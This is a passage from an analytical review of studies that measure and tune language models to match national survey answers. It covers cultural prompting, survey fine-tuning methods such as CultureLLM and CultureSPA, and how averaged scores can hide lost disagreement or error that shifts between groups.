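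A less demanding check would keep the survey but change the questions. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, using a different kind of prompt. They turned each respondent's answers to the cultural-map questions into a short description of that person's values, and had a model answer as that person. They then averaged the results for each country and scored them on other World Values Survey questions. Across twelve models and ten countries, these personas usually gave smaller errors than naming only the country, with the largest gains in places such as Ghana.

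So the answers to the map questions contain information that carries over to other topics. This is mildly encouraging for Eren and colleagues' approach, but the two methods get their information from different sources. Abels and colleagues gave the model real survey data about the population, and adding nationality to a persona that already contained this data made only a modest difference. DSPy's instruction had to work for countries whose data the search had never used, so the facts about those countries had to come from the model.

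### User, persona or forecast

Country prompts also differ in what they ask the model to do. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three prompts that read, in English, "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" and "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" They tested these prompts in 13 combinations of country and language, including Arabic in Egypt and French in Canada. A fourth version used the local language and named no country.

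The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the human ones, compared with its default answers in English. Positive numbers are improvements, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
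| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts someone from the country | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the three country prompts worked about equally well. The improvements were small compared with how far the answers moved. When GPT-5.4 made predictions, its answers moved 0.261 from its defaults but came only 0.073 closer to the human distributions. Some of this shortfall comes from comparing single replies with distributions, but some of it is error. When asked to predict the answers of people in Great Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen3-235B changed many of its answers and ended up slightly further from the human distributions in all three countries. About 40 percent of its answers for these countries got worse, and only a quarter got better.

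The prompts worked best for Jordan in three of the models, and also worked well for Egypt, India and China. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern with much older models. Prompts help most with countries that are far from the model's defaults and can do harm where the defaults were already close. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts near a country has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. But Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the improvements were concentrated on well-known contrasts, especially religion. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4 predicted far higher levels for India than Indians had reported, and missed China's unusually high trust. The models seem to capture large differences between countries, such as Finland and Jordan, but not smaller ones, such as those between Britain and Canada.

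Jais, an Arabic-centred model, moved an average of 0.022 further from the answers of Arabic-speaking respondents when asked to predict them, while all four general models moved closer. The version tested had only eight billion parameters, so its size may explain the result better than its training does.

### Prompting in the country's own language

The table above gives little evidence that a question in Hindi brings out Indian values without any mention of India, even though so much Hindi text comes from Indians. The most thorough study of this idea, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), also found little support for it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn collected 332,640 answers by putting 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's Values Survey Module to ten models in eleven languages, with native speakers correcting the translations.

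For each question, they then correlated the differences between countries in the models' answers with the differences between the human populations. For the World Values Survey, the average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt was in the local language and also named the culture, and 0.44 when it named the culture in English. For Hofstede's dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but much of the change was unrelated to how the populations differ.

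Translation may account for some of this noise. The German version of a question about casual sex mentions frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal relationship. But the human respondents also answered these translated questions, so differences in wording can't fully explain why the models' answers fit worse.

A model's answers could be too liberal by the same amount for every country and still have a correlation of 1 with the survey across countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore also compared whole profiles of answers, country by country. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian person's answers, the models' profile had a correlation of 0.20 with that of Indian respondents and 0.67 with that of Germans. For Brazil the figures were 0.40 and 0.76. Prompting changed the answers, but they always remained closest to those of the Netherlands,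 Germany, the United States and Japan. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found the same ordering with Hofstede's questionnaire and six models, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15.2 percent, while staying in English and naming China reduced it by 29.8 percent. Doing both reduced it by about 21.5 percent. A second paper by the pair, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), covers eight models and six countries. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the models but increased it by 27 percent for Llama 3.1. All eight gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France when told to answer as French people.

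The exact distances in these two papers should be treated with caution. Hofstede's formulas add a constant to each dimension, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that the constants behind the published country scores are not public, so absolute scores can't be compared. Luther and Brown chose constants that centred their own models' results, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models and prompts are in the study. DeepSeek-V3.1's default answers were 76.25 points from the United States in one paper and 52.13 in the other, though the number of simulated respondents also differed. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's correlations don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that naming the culture in a prompt matters more than the prompt's language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, likewise conclude that a model can be skilled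 in a language without reflecting its speakers' values.

### Knowing a country and being aligned with it

A country prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or the answers it gives without the prompt. A better score under such a prompt may therefore reflect only the model's ability to predict a group's answers, which requires knowledge of a country but not agreement with its values.

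The best evidence for this reading comes from the forecasting results in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to the human answers when asked to predict a person's answers than when asked to play that person in all 13 combinations of country and language. Qwen3-235B did so in 11, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 7. If role play worked by making a model take on a country's values, it would be odd if simply asking for a prediction worked better. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some further support. It identifies internal mechanisms that make answers more local, and the same mechanisms work across languages and tasks, as one would expect if the model already had the knowledge and needed only a cue to use it.

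On this view, even "better group prediction" overstates what prompt optimisation achieves. The search finds a prompt that draws out more of what the model already knows, without making the model a better predictor. This is useful, but a prompt can't draw out knowledge the model lacks. Once a search reaches that limit, any further gain must come from facts written into the prompt or from peculiarities of the questions. Nobody has measured where the limit lies for the ten cultural-map questions, so we can't tell how much of Llama 4's improvement came from drawing out knowledge it already had.

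Some users, however, want a model that adapts when prompted. Tao and colleagues mention people who have to write in English at work but would rather convey their own culture's values than American ones. A company with customers in Jordan could put a country prompt in the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so its customers would never see the default answers. For these purposes, a model that adapts well on request is aligned in the sense that matters, and the improvement counts even though it disappears with the prompt.

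The reply succeeds for such uses, but it implies that the conversations themselves should be tested. There is some evidence that prompts affect advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* reports that models judged depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they read the same information in English instead of Chinese. Naming a culture also seemed to affect their judgements, but the effect depended on the model. A company could not have worked out the effect on its own product from a survey score.

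Longer answers can also show how shallow the adaptation is. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described the ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Each model could still have chosen an accurate number on the answer scale.

Asking a model to speak for a country is also different from telling it where the user lives. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should change its answers because a user says "I am from Jordan". The case for doing so is weaker, since the user has not asked to be treated as a typical Jordanian. A model that assumed every Andorran user would give Andorra's most common answer about interest in politics would be wrong about seven in ten of them.

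## What a model learns from training on survey answers

Survey fine-tuning trains a model further on survey questions paired with people's answers. Unlike a country prompt, it changes the model's weights, so the model can learn new facts about a population. The model can also learn things unrelated to any particular population, and these raise the survey-matching score too.

### From questionnaire to training signal

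Researchers first pair survey questions with groups. For example, they might pair the World Values Survey question on interest in politics with Andorra. In the prompt, they ask how someone from Andorra would answer, label the options with letters, and end at a point where the next token should be one of those letters. They then choose a training target, which can be the group's most common answer, the answers of individual members one at a time, or the full distribution of answers.

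The model reads the prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Training on distributions uses only the logits of the option letters, $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and converts them into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{z_j}}.$$

If $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$, the Kullback-Leibler loss that Cao and colleagues used is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

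The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for any answer people gave approaches zero. Its slope with respect to each logit is $q_i-p_i$, the model's probability minus the human share. A model that gave each option on the Andorran question 25 percent would put "very interested" 9.8 points too high, so a training step would lower that option's logit and raise the other three.

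Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Cao and colleagues set $r=8$ and $\alpha=32$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the developer trains 65,536 new numbers instead of adjusting 16.8 million old ones.

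### What each target rewards

The table gives the loss (lower is better) for three ways of answering the Andorran question. For the first two targets, the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target answer. The middle column averages this loss over all Andorran respondents.

| Model's probabilities | Modal answer as target | Individual answers as target | Full distribution as target |
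|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra's own shares | 1.24 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 25% for each option | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| 97% "somewhat interested", 1% for each other option | 0.03 | 3.28 | 1.92 |

Training on the modal answer rewards confidence, just as exact-match scoring does. Under the other two targets, individual answers and the full distribution, a model scores best by matching the Andorran public exactly. The columns for these two targets differ by a constant 1.36, which depends only on how divided the Andorrans are, so both train the model towards the same distribution, though individual answers do so more noisily. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on individual answers to three surveys, and after roughly 3,000 examples the models' typical spread of answers was close to the human one.

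Cao and colleagues tried other losses on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Average similarity to the human answers, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.823 with the Kullback-Leibler loss, 0.778 with cross-entropy, 0.771 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.756 with the Wasserstein distance. The gap between the first two is odd, because cross-entropy calculated against the full distribution differs from the Kullback-Leibler loss only by a constant and should have trained the same model. Either they used a different target for cross-entropy or some of the gaps reflect variation between training runs, so the ranking is weak evidence about which loss is best.

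### Forty-six countries and 150 questions

Cao and colleagues wanted to find out how well a model could simulate surveys when trained to do so. They took the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, kept the 65 countries with more than 1,000 respondents, and divided both countries and questions into groups.

The training set paired 46 countries with 150 questions on subjects such as social values, trust, migration and corruption, giving 6,841 pairs. The researchers kept 35 questions on religion and ethics for validation and about 60 on politics for testing. They also held out eight countries in Africa and an overlapping group of eleven with medium GDP, from Peru to New Zealand. The five test sets combined these groups so that the country, the question or both were new to the model.

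The experiment involved training seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two were versions of Vicuna, an early chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the Instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The other three were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. All seven are now old and small, but the experiment is still useful because of its wrong-country control, which replaced the country in each test prompt with one drawn at random.

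### How much of the gain needs the right country

Averaged over the five test sets, Llama3-8B-Instruct's similarity to the human answers rose from 0.613 before training to 0.823 afterwards. With random countries in the prompts, the trained model still scored 0.786. The share of the gain that didn't need the right country is therefore

$$\frac{0.786-0.613}{0.823-0.613}\approx 82\%.$$

The same calculation for all seven models gives very different shares:

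| Model | Before training | After training, random country | After training, right country | Share of gain kept with random countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna1.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna1.5-13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
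| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

The shares vary mainly because the models had different scores before training. After training, all seven scored between 0.786 and 0.796 with random countries, and the right country added between 0.015 and 0.037. Models that started with worse scores gained more from what training teaches about surveys in general, so the country-specific part is a smaller share of their improvement.

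The shares also depend on the measure. With the Wasserstein distance, they range from about 63 to 88 percent, and the share for Llama3-8B-Base is 77 percent instead of 47. The percentages are best read as a rough guide. Usually more than half of the gain, and sometimes nearly all of it, remains when the prompt names the wrong country.

Training made the models use the country's name more. Before training, giving the right country instead of a random one changed the score by at most 0.014, and for Distil-Qwen-7B it made the score slightly worse. Cao and colleagues take the larger difference after training as a sign that the models had picked up cultural nuances. They report an average drop of 16.7 percent with random countries, but the scores in their results give a drop of about 3 percent.

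### Calibration and typical answers

Much of what the models learned seems to be calibration, meaning giving each answer a probability that matches how often people choose it. The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Llama 3 that share the same original network. Before survey training, the base model scored 0.765 and the Instruct model 0.613. Instruction training often makes a model put nearly all its probability on one option, which scores badly when the public is divided. After survey training, the two models scored almost the same, and nearly three-quarters of the Instruct model's gain only raised it to the base model's starting score.

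The models could also learn how survey answers are typically distributed. For questions in the training set, this includes how people around the world answered them, which is a good first guess for a new country. For new questions, the models can use only general patterns.

A second check by Cao and colleagues suggests that some of what the model learned was tied to the position of the options. When they shuffled the options, the trained Llama3-8B-Instruct model's average score fell from 0.823 to 0.782. This drop is small compared with the effect of training, as they note, but it is slightly larger than the drop from naming the wrong country. By this measure, the order of the options affected the trained model's score about as much as the country named.

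Position effects are one reason some researchers avoid reading the probabilities of option letters. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models answered survey questions in their own words, without seeing the options, and a second model sorted the replies into answer categories. The paper's main findings also held with option-letter probabilities, so this simpler method isn't necessarily misleading, but a model trained directly on those probabilities has more opportunity to exploit it.

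### When countries resemble one another

A model with an 82 percent share may still have learned a fair amount about countries. People in different countries often give similar answers, so a prediction for the wrong country can still be fairly accurate.

Suppose training raises a model's score from 0.613 to a perfect 1 when the prompt names the right country, and the answers of two randomly chosen countries have an average similarity of 0.90. With random countries in the prompts, the trained model would score 0.90, so by the calculation above, 74 percent of its gain would not need the right country. The control measures how much the score depends on naming the right country, which can be very little even for a model that predicts every country's answers well.

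A helpful comparison would be a predictor that gives every new country the average answer of the training countries. A model that couldn't beat it would have shown no knowledge of national differences. Cao and colleagues report such a baseline, with a similarity of only 0.51 to 0.52 on questions from the training set, but the figures are hard to believe. On new questions, where the baseline falls back on a uniform guess, it scored about 0.36. A uniform guess on a four-option question scores at least 0.45, and that low only if everyone in the country gives the same answer. Cao and colleagues probably computed the baseline in some other way, so it can't be used to measure how much the trained models learned about national differences.

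Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions for the same question varied less from country to country than the human answers did, both before and after training. Training made the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 slightly more varied and those of the Instruct version less varied, until the two showed about the same variety.

For the Instruct model, the target score rose while the variety in its answers across countries moved further from the human level. That meets the working test for a Goodhart effect if the purpose is to compare countries. The case is not strong, because much of the earlier variety may have been noise. Before training, naming the right country improved the model's score by only 0.014, so most of the differences it produced between countries can't have been very accurate.

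### New questions and a new survey

The Llama and Vicuna models had much more trouble with new questions than with new countries. The trained Llama3-8B-Instruct model averaged 0.886 on questions it had seen, asked about new countries, and 0.781 on new questions. Naming the right country raised its score by about 0.056 on seen questions and by 0.020 to 0.032 on new ones. The model had learned something about how countries differ on the questions it trained on, but less than half of this advantage carried over to questions about politics. The three Qwen models, by contrast, scored nearly as well on new questions as on old ones.

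Cao and colleagues then tested two of the models on questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. In ten of the training countries, Llama3-8B-Instruct's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767, and the share of questions on which it picked the country's modal answer rose from 47 to 56 percent. Vicuna1.5-7B's similarity rose less, from 0.690 to 0.725. The improvement isn't limited to one questionnaire. But the Pew test had no wrong-country control, and better calibration alone would raise scores on any multiple-choice survey. Suh and colleagues have since trained models on a larger collection of American questions called SubPOP.

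Another way to look for learning about groups is to train on the differences between them. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, argue that models judge differences better than levels: a model may not know how many people like sports cars, but it can tell that young people like them more than the middle-aged do. Their method has two stages:

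1. They train the model on each group's answer distribution in the usual way.
2. They take pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as living in a town or in the country, and estimate how answers typically shift between them. They then train the model to reproduce that shift, adjusting only its predictions for the smaller group, where the survey data are noisiest.

They also added a baseline that earlier studies had left out, the small sample of survey answers used to train the model. A model trained on that sample should match the full results better than the sample itself does. Across five surveys, the raw samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results, on a scale that Huang and colleagues did not normalise. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 gave 0.139, slightly worse than using no model, while the two-stage method gave 0.113. Two Qwen models slightly outperformed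 the samples with ordinary fine-tuning.

On the test sets from Cao and colleagues' study, the second stage again reduced the error, though by less. These results suggest that ordinary training leaves some knowledge about groups unused. Huang and colleagues did not run a wrong-country control either, so it is unknown how much of the extra gain depends on the group in the prompt.

### CultureLLM and fifty reworded questions

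*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier method, used far less survey data. Its targets were a culture's average answers to 50 World Values Survey questions. For Arabic culture, for example, it averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq.

Fifty examples are too few for stable training, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions without changing the answers. Five new sentence patterns per question, each with two sets of synonyms, produced 500 additional examples. Fifty human raters gave the rewordings an average of 4.60 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. At least one rewording changed it, turning the goal of making one's parents proud into the hope "to bring vanity to my parents".

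Li and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures. They used the survey as training data for other tasks, mainly detecting offensive or hateful language, so they tested the models on those tasks instead of using a survey-matching score. They reported an 8.1 percent improvement over GPT-3.5. Training on the original 50 questions alone helped with some tasks and hurt others. Adding 500 rewordings helped more consistently, but the results got worse with 1,000, which they suspected was due to overfitting.

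With this method, a survey score could easily rise through memorisation. The 500 additional examples attach the same 50 answers to different wording, so they add no new information about any culture. A model trained on them would probably do well on those 50 questions even if a tester rephrased them, so rewording a question doesn't make it held-out.

Later work also casts doubt on how much the trained models learned about each culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer open models and attributed the gains largely to better instruction following. The base version of Llama 3.1 gave unusable replies 20.1 percent of the time before training and 14.7 percent afterwards. A model trained on one culture's answers often did not score best on that culture's test. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' models kept most of their gains when the prompt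 named the wrong country.

### CultureSPA and the model's own answers

Survey training can even raise the score without any human answers. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, call their method CultureSPA. They applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct as follows:

1. The model writes about 13,000 new survey questions, using 260 questions from the World Values Survey as examples.
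2. It answers each new question once without a country in the prompt, and once for each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which naming the country changed the answer, which left 62,127 examples.
4. They train the model on the changed answers, with the country still in the prompt.

The score compares the model's single answers with each country's majority answers, where 100 is a perfect match. The original model averaged 62.29 with no country in the prompt and 66.22 with one. Training raised the average with the same country prompts to 67.29, or to 68.01 if the model's training answers also took into account how the country related to others. Training therefore added about a quarter to a half as much as naming the country had. Mistral-7B, a French model, improved more, from 61.7 to 65.6.

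The gain can't come from new information about people's answers, because the training included none. Most likely, the model learned to change its answers more when a prompt names a country. Naming a country tends to change the answers too little, so a larger change will often help. It can also make answers worse when the model is wrong about a country, and the basic version of the method slightly lowered the scores for Ethiopia, Germany and China.

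A comparison of training sets supports this explanation. When Xu and colleagues trained on cases in which naming the country had made no difference to the answer, the match with Asian and African countries got markedly worse. Training on a random mixture of cases improved the scores, and training only on cases in which naming the country had changed the answer improved them most. In the version that considered other countries, training also raised the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities between countries and the pattern in the human data from 0.87 to 0.92. At least some of the gain therefore seems to be country-specific, though a wrong-country control would test this more directly.

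The trained model's score probably doesn't come from practising on close copies of the test questions, even though the 260 example questions were also used as the test. When Xu and colleagues used only one example question for each of 13 topics, the model scored 67.28, almost exactly the same as with all 260.

CultureSPA is thus closer to prompt optimisation than to Cao and colleagues' training. It stores in the model's weights some of what a better prompt might have drawn out, and it can't correct errors the model makes consistently about a country. Xu and colleagues report the trained models' scores only for prompts that name a country, so their results don't show whether the default answers also changed.

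## What a better average score can hide

A survey-matching score is an average over many questions, people and countries. Tuning can raise it even if the model's answers reflect less of the disagreement within a country, or become less accurate for some groups of people while improving for others. Two of the training studies already mentioned, by Ziaei and by Czolgowski and Iyasele, looked for these problems.

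### Higher accuracy with half the spread

Ziaei tested eleven models without survey training and five versions trained on the World Values Survey. Each model read descriptions of real respondents, one at a time, and answered as that person by choosing a number on the answer scale. The descriptions were about 60 words long and covered the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and rough position on the cultural map. Training used up to 100,000 answers to 15 questions from twelve countries. The test used 10,000 answers to six other questions.

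The five versions used three kinds of training. Supervised training trains the model to reproduce each respondent's own answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, here the respondent's own and a different one from somebody else, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers and receives a reward for each. One version rewarded answers that matched the respondent's, and another rewarded answers that were common in the respondent's country.

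| Model and survey training | Accuracy | Dispersion retention (1 is ideal) | Wasserstein distance, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, none | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, none | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for matching | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
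| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The trained Tulu model was the most accurate of all sixteen, at 57.9 percent, but a predictor that always gives each question's most common answer scores 52.6 percent on the same test. One that gives the most common answer in the respondent's country scores 63.2 percent, though this score is slightly inflated because Ziaei took the most common answers from the test data. Neither predictor uses any information about the respondent beyond their country, and the second gives everyone in a country the same answer to a question. Tulu's accuracy is halfway between the two, so it could have gained most of its 8.2 points by giving typical answers more often.

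The loss of spread varied widely by country. The trained Tulu model kept 87 percent of the human spread in Great Britain and at least 70 percent in the other four Western countries, but only 25 percent in Kenya, 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria. Yet accuracy was higher for Nigeria (60.9 percent) and Ethiopia (66.5 percent) than for Great Britain (53.5 percent). Where most people agree, a model can be accurate by giving only the majority's answer.

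One test question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents. It was right 79 percent of the time, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A researcher who relied on the model would conclude that no Kenyan considers wife-beating justifiable. Survey training can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o also showed no spread on this question without such training. The Qwen version trained with DPO kept about as much spread as the human answers. Ziaei thinks the Tulu model had learned the socially desirable answer, and it may well have learned it before it saw any survey data.

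The test has only six questions, and two of them also helped determine the respondents' positions on the cultural map. Without those two, survey training still raised Tulu's accuracy and lowered its dispersion retention, but by 5.5 points instead of 8.2 and by 0.07 instead of 0.14, so the size of the effects depends a good deal on the questions.

All five trained versions moved closer to the human distributions on Wasserstein distance, even though their answers lost spread. Both can happen because the distance also depends on where the answers lie. Suppose that 50, 30 and 20 percent of people choose options 1, 2 and 3, and that a model chooses them 10, 20 and 70 percent of the time. Its unnormalised distance from the people is 0.9. If training makes the model choose option 1 every time, the distance falls to 0.7, even though its answers no longer show any disagreement.

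### Why a best guess varies less than people do

A short description can't determine a person's opinions. If $Y$ is the answer and $X$ the description, the variance of the answers in a country has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The total variance in people's answers is the sum of the variance between groups with different descriptions and the variance among people who share a description. Suppose half a country is religious and half is not, their average answers to a question are 8 and 4, and answers within each half have a variance of 5. The total variance is $4+5=9$, so the standard deviation is 3. A predictor that gives each person the average for their half answers 8 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Its dispersion retention, the ratio of the predicted standard deviation to the actual one, is 0.67,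 even though it uses all the information in the description.

From about 462,000 survey records, Ziaei estimated that such a predictor would keep only 0.31 of the human spread on the six test questions. By that standard, Tulu's 0.50 is unsurprising. The results for three African countries are harder to explain this way. The trained model's spread there was below the predictor's, which would be 0.31 in Nigeria, 0.38 in Ethiopia and 0.33 in Kenya, so it missed differences that were predictable from the descriptions. In the Western countries, the model had about twice the predictor's spread, but that isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy, because a model can also exaggerate the differences between descriptions.

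Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of answers, as in the Andorran example, so random draws from the model could in principle keep all the spread. Ziaei attributes the narrowing partly to this loss and writes that a model trained with it converges on the average answer for each description, but that is true of squared error, not cross-entropy.

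Random draws barely helped the trained Tulu model, however, because it had come to put almost all its probability on one answer for each person. The main test took the model's most probable answer. When Ziaei sampled from its full distribution instead, only 3.7 percent of the answers changed, and dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

### Training that favours the majority

Preference training can produce this certainty even when its data contain the full range of human opinion. Take the example with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and suppose that everyone has the same description. For each person, the trainer pairs their own answer with one from a randomly chosen person who disagrees. Among the pairs that set option 1 against option 2, about 58 percent favour option 1. A model that gave both options equal probability before training would, at the optimum of DPO, prefer option 1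 by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-0.3}{1-0.5}\right)^{1/\beta}=1.4^{20}\approx 840,$$

where $\beta=0.05$ is Ziaei's setting for how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The human ratio is 1.67. Ziaei's models trained for one pass through the data and probably stopped far short of this optimum, but the pressure is towards the majority answer throughout.

Rewarding common answers fails for a simpler reason. Suppose each answer earns a reward equal to the share of people who gave it. A model that always gives the modal answer earns 0.50. One that reproduces the human shares exactly earns

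$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38.$$

The faithful model receives less reward because half its answers are minority answers, as they should be. Ziaei's version of the reward divided each share by the largest one, which still favors the modal answer, 1.00 to 0.76. The result was the lowest dispersion retention in the study, 0.21, with no dispersion retained on a question about the importance of family.

If a reward judges one answer at a time, a model can always do best by repeating a single answer to each question. Its expected reward is an average of the rewards for each option, weighted by how often it gives that option, so no mix of answers can score higher than always giving the option with the highest reward. To favour a spread of answers that matches the survey, the trainer has to score many answers together or score the model's probabilities directly.

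### How much spread survey training removes

General training removed far more of the spread in Tulu's answers than the later survey training did. Tulu's base model, Llama 3.1, had a dispersion retention of 1.22, so its answers varied more than the human ones. The first stage of general instruction training cut this to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also opened a gap between Western and non-Western countries. The base model's dispersion retention was almost the same in both (1.21 and 1.22), but after instruction training it was 0.81 in Western countries and 0.43 in non-Western ones. Survey training later widened the gap slightly, lowering retention from 0.86 to 0.76 in Western countries and from 0.49 to 0.33 in non-Western ones.

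The base model's Wasserstein distance, 0.52, was the lowest in the study. The trained Tulu model's was 0.55, so on this measure survey training only returned the model to about the base model's level.

Training on survey data can also restore the spread of answers, as it did for Skobelev and colleagues after roughly 3,000 examples. They measured how often two answers from the same group match, which is 38 percent of the time in the example above. Before training, three of their four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Afterwards, the median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model and survey. Small training sets could make the ratio worse, as with one Qwen model whose ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before falling. Skobelev and colleagues used supervised training and read the answer probabilities directly, which probably explains much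 of the difference from Ziaei's result. Their figures are also medians over thousands of combinations of question and group, so they could hide a case like Nigeria's. A model can also reproduce how much a group disagrees but get the majority's answer wrong.

A test on new questions gave a more mixed result. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered predictions for 22 questions before a survey of the Baltimore area began. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answering as 1,271 earlier respondents, produced an average variance of 0.06, against 0.10 among the people who later took part. Two versions trained on earlier waves of the survey were better at ranking the questions by how much they divided people, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 instead of 0.31. Both still underestimated the variance, and neither ranked the average answers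 any better than the original model. The original model's answer distributions differed detectably from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions, and those of the trained versions differed on 21 and 22.

Ziaei also tried to restore the spread without retraining by sending a random 5 percent of the questions to the untrained Qwen model. On the part of the test set reserved for this, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 points. Nigeria's dispersion retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

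Some of this recovery may be little more than noise. Suppose a model answers the wife-beating question with 1 for 95 percent of Nigerians and with 5 for the other 5 percent, chosen at random. The standard deviation of its answers would be 0.87, or 44 percent of the Nigerian figure of 1.99, even though the answers would not show which Nigerians disagree. Dispersion retention would be a poor target because a developer could raise it by adding random answers, just as one can raise accuracy by removing dissent.

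### Error that moves to another group

Czolgowski and Iyasele examined a different kind of loss, in which training helps the people it targets at the expense of others. They built 63 personas from combinations of country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Each model answered a single question 100 times as each persona, rating the importance of God from 1 to 10. The error was the normalised Wasserstein distance between these answers and those of matching World Values Survey respondents.

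For the Polish model Bielik-11B, the five worst-matched personas were all American. The researchers trained the model on these personas' most common answers to 236 other questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes. The error on the question about God fell for all five, by an average of 16.8 percent. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289.

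The rest of the personas fared differently. The error rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, by an average of 50.2 percent, and fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones, by an average of 10.4 percent. Adding the reported changes to the original averages gives these errors by country:

| Country | Personas | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Slovakia | 23 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
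| United States | 17 | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| All | 63 | 0.232 | 0.245 |

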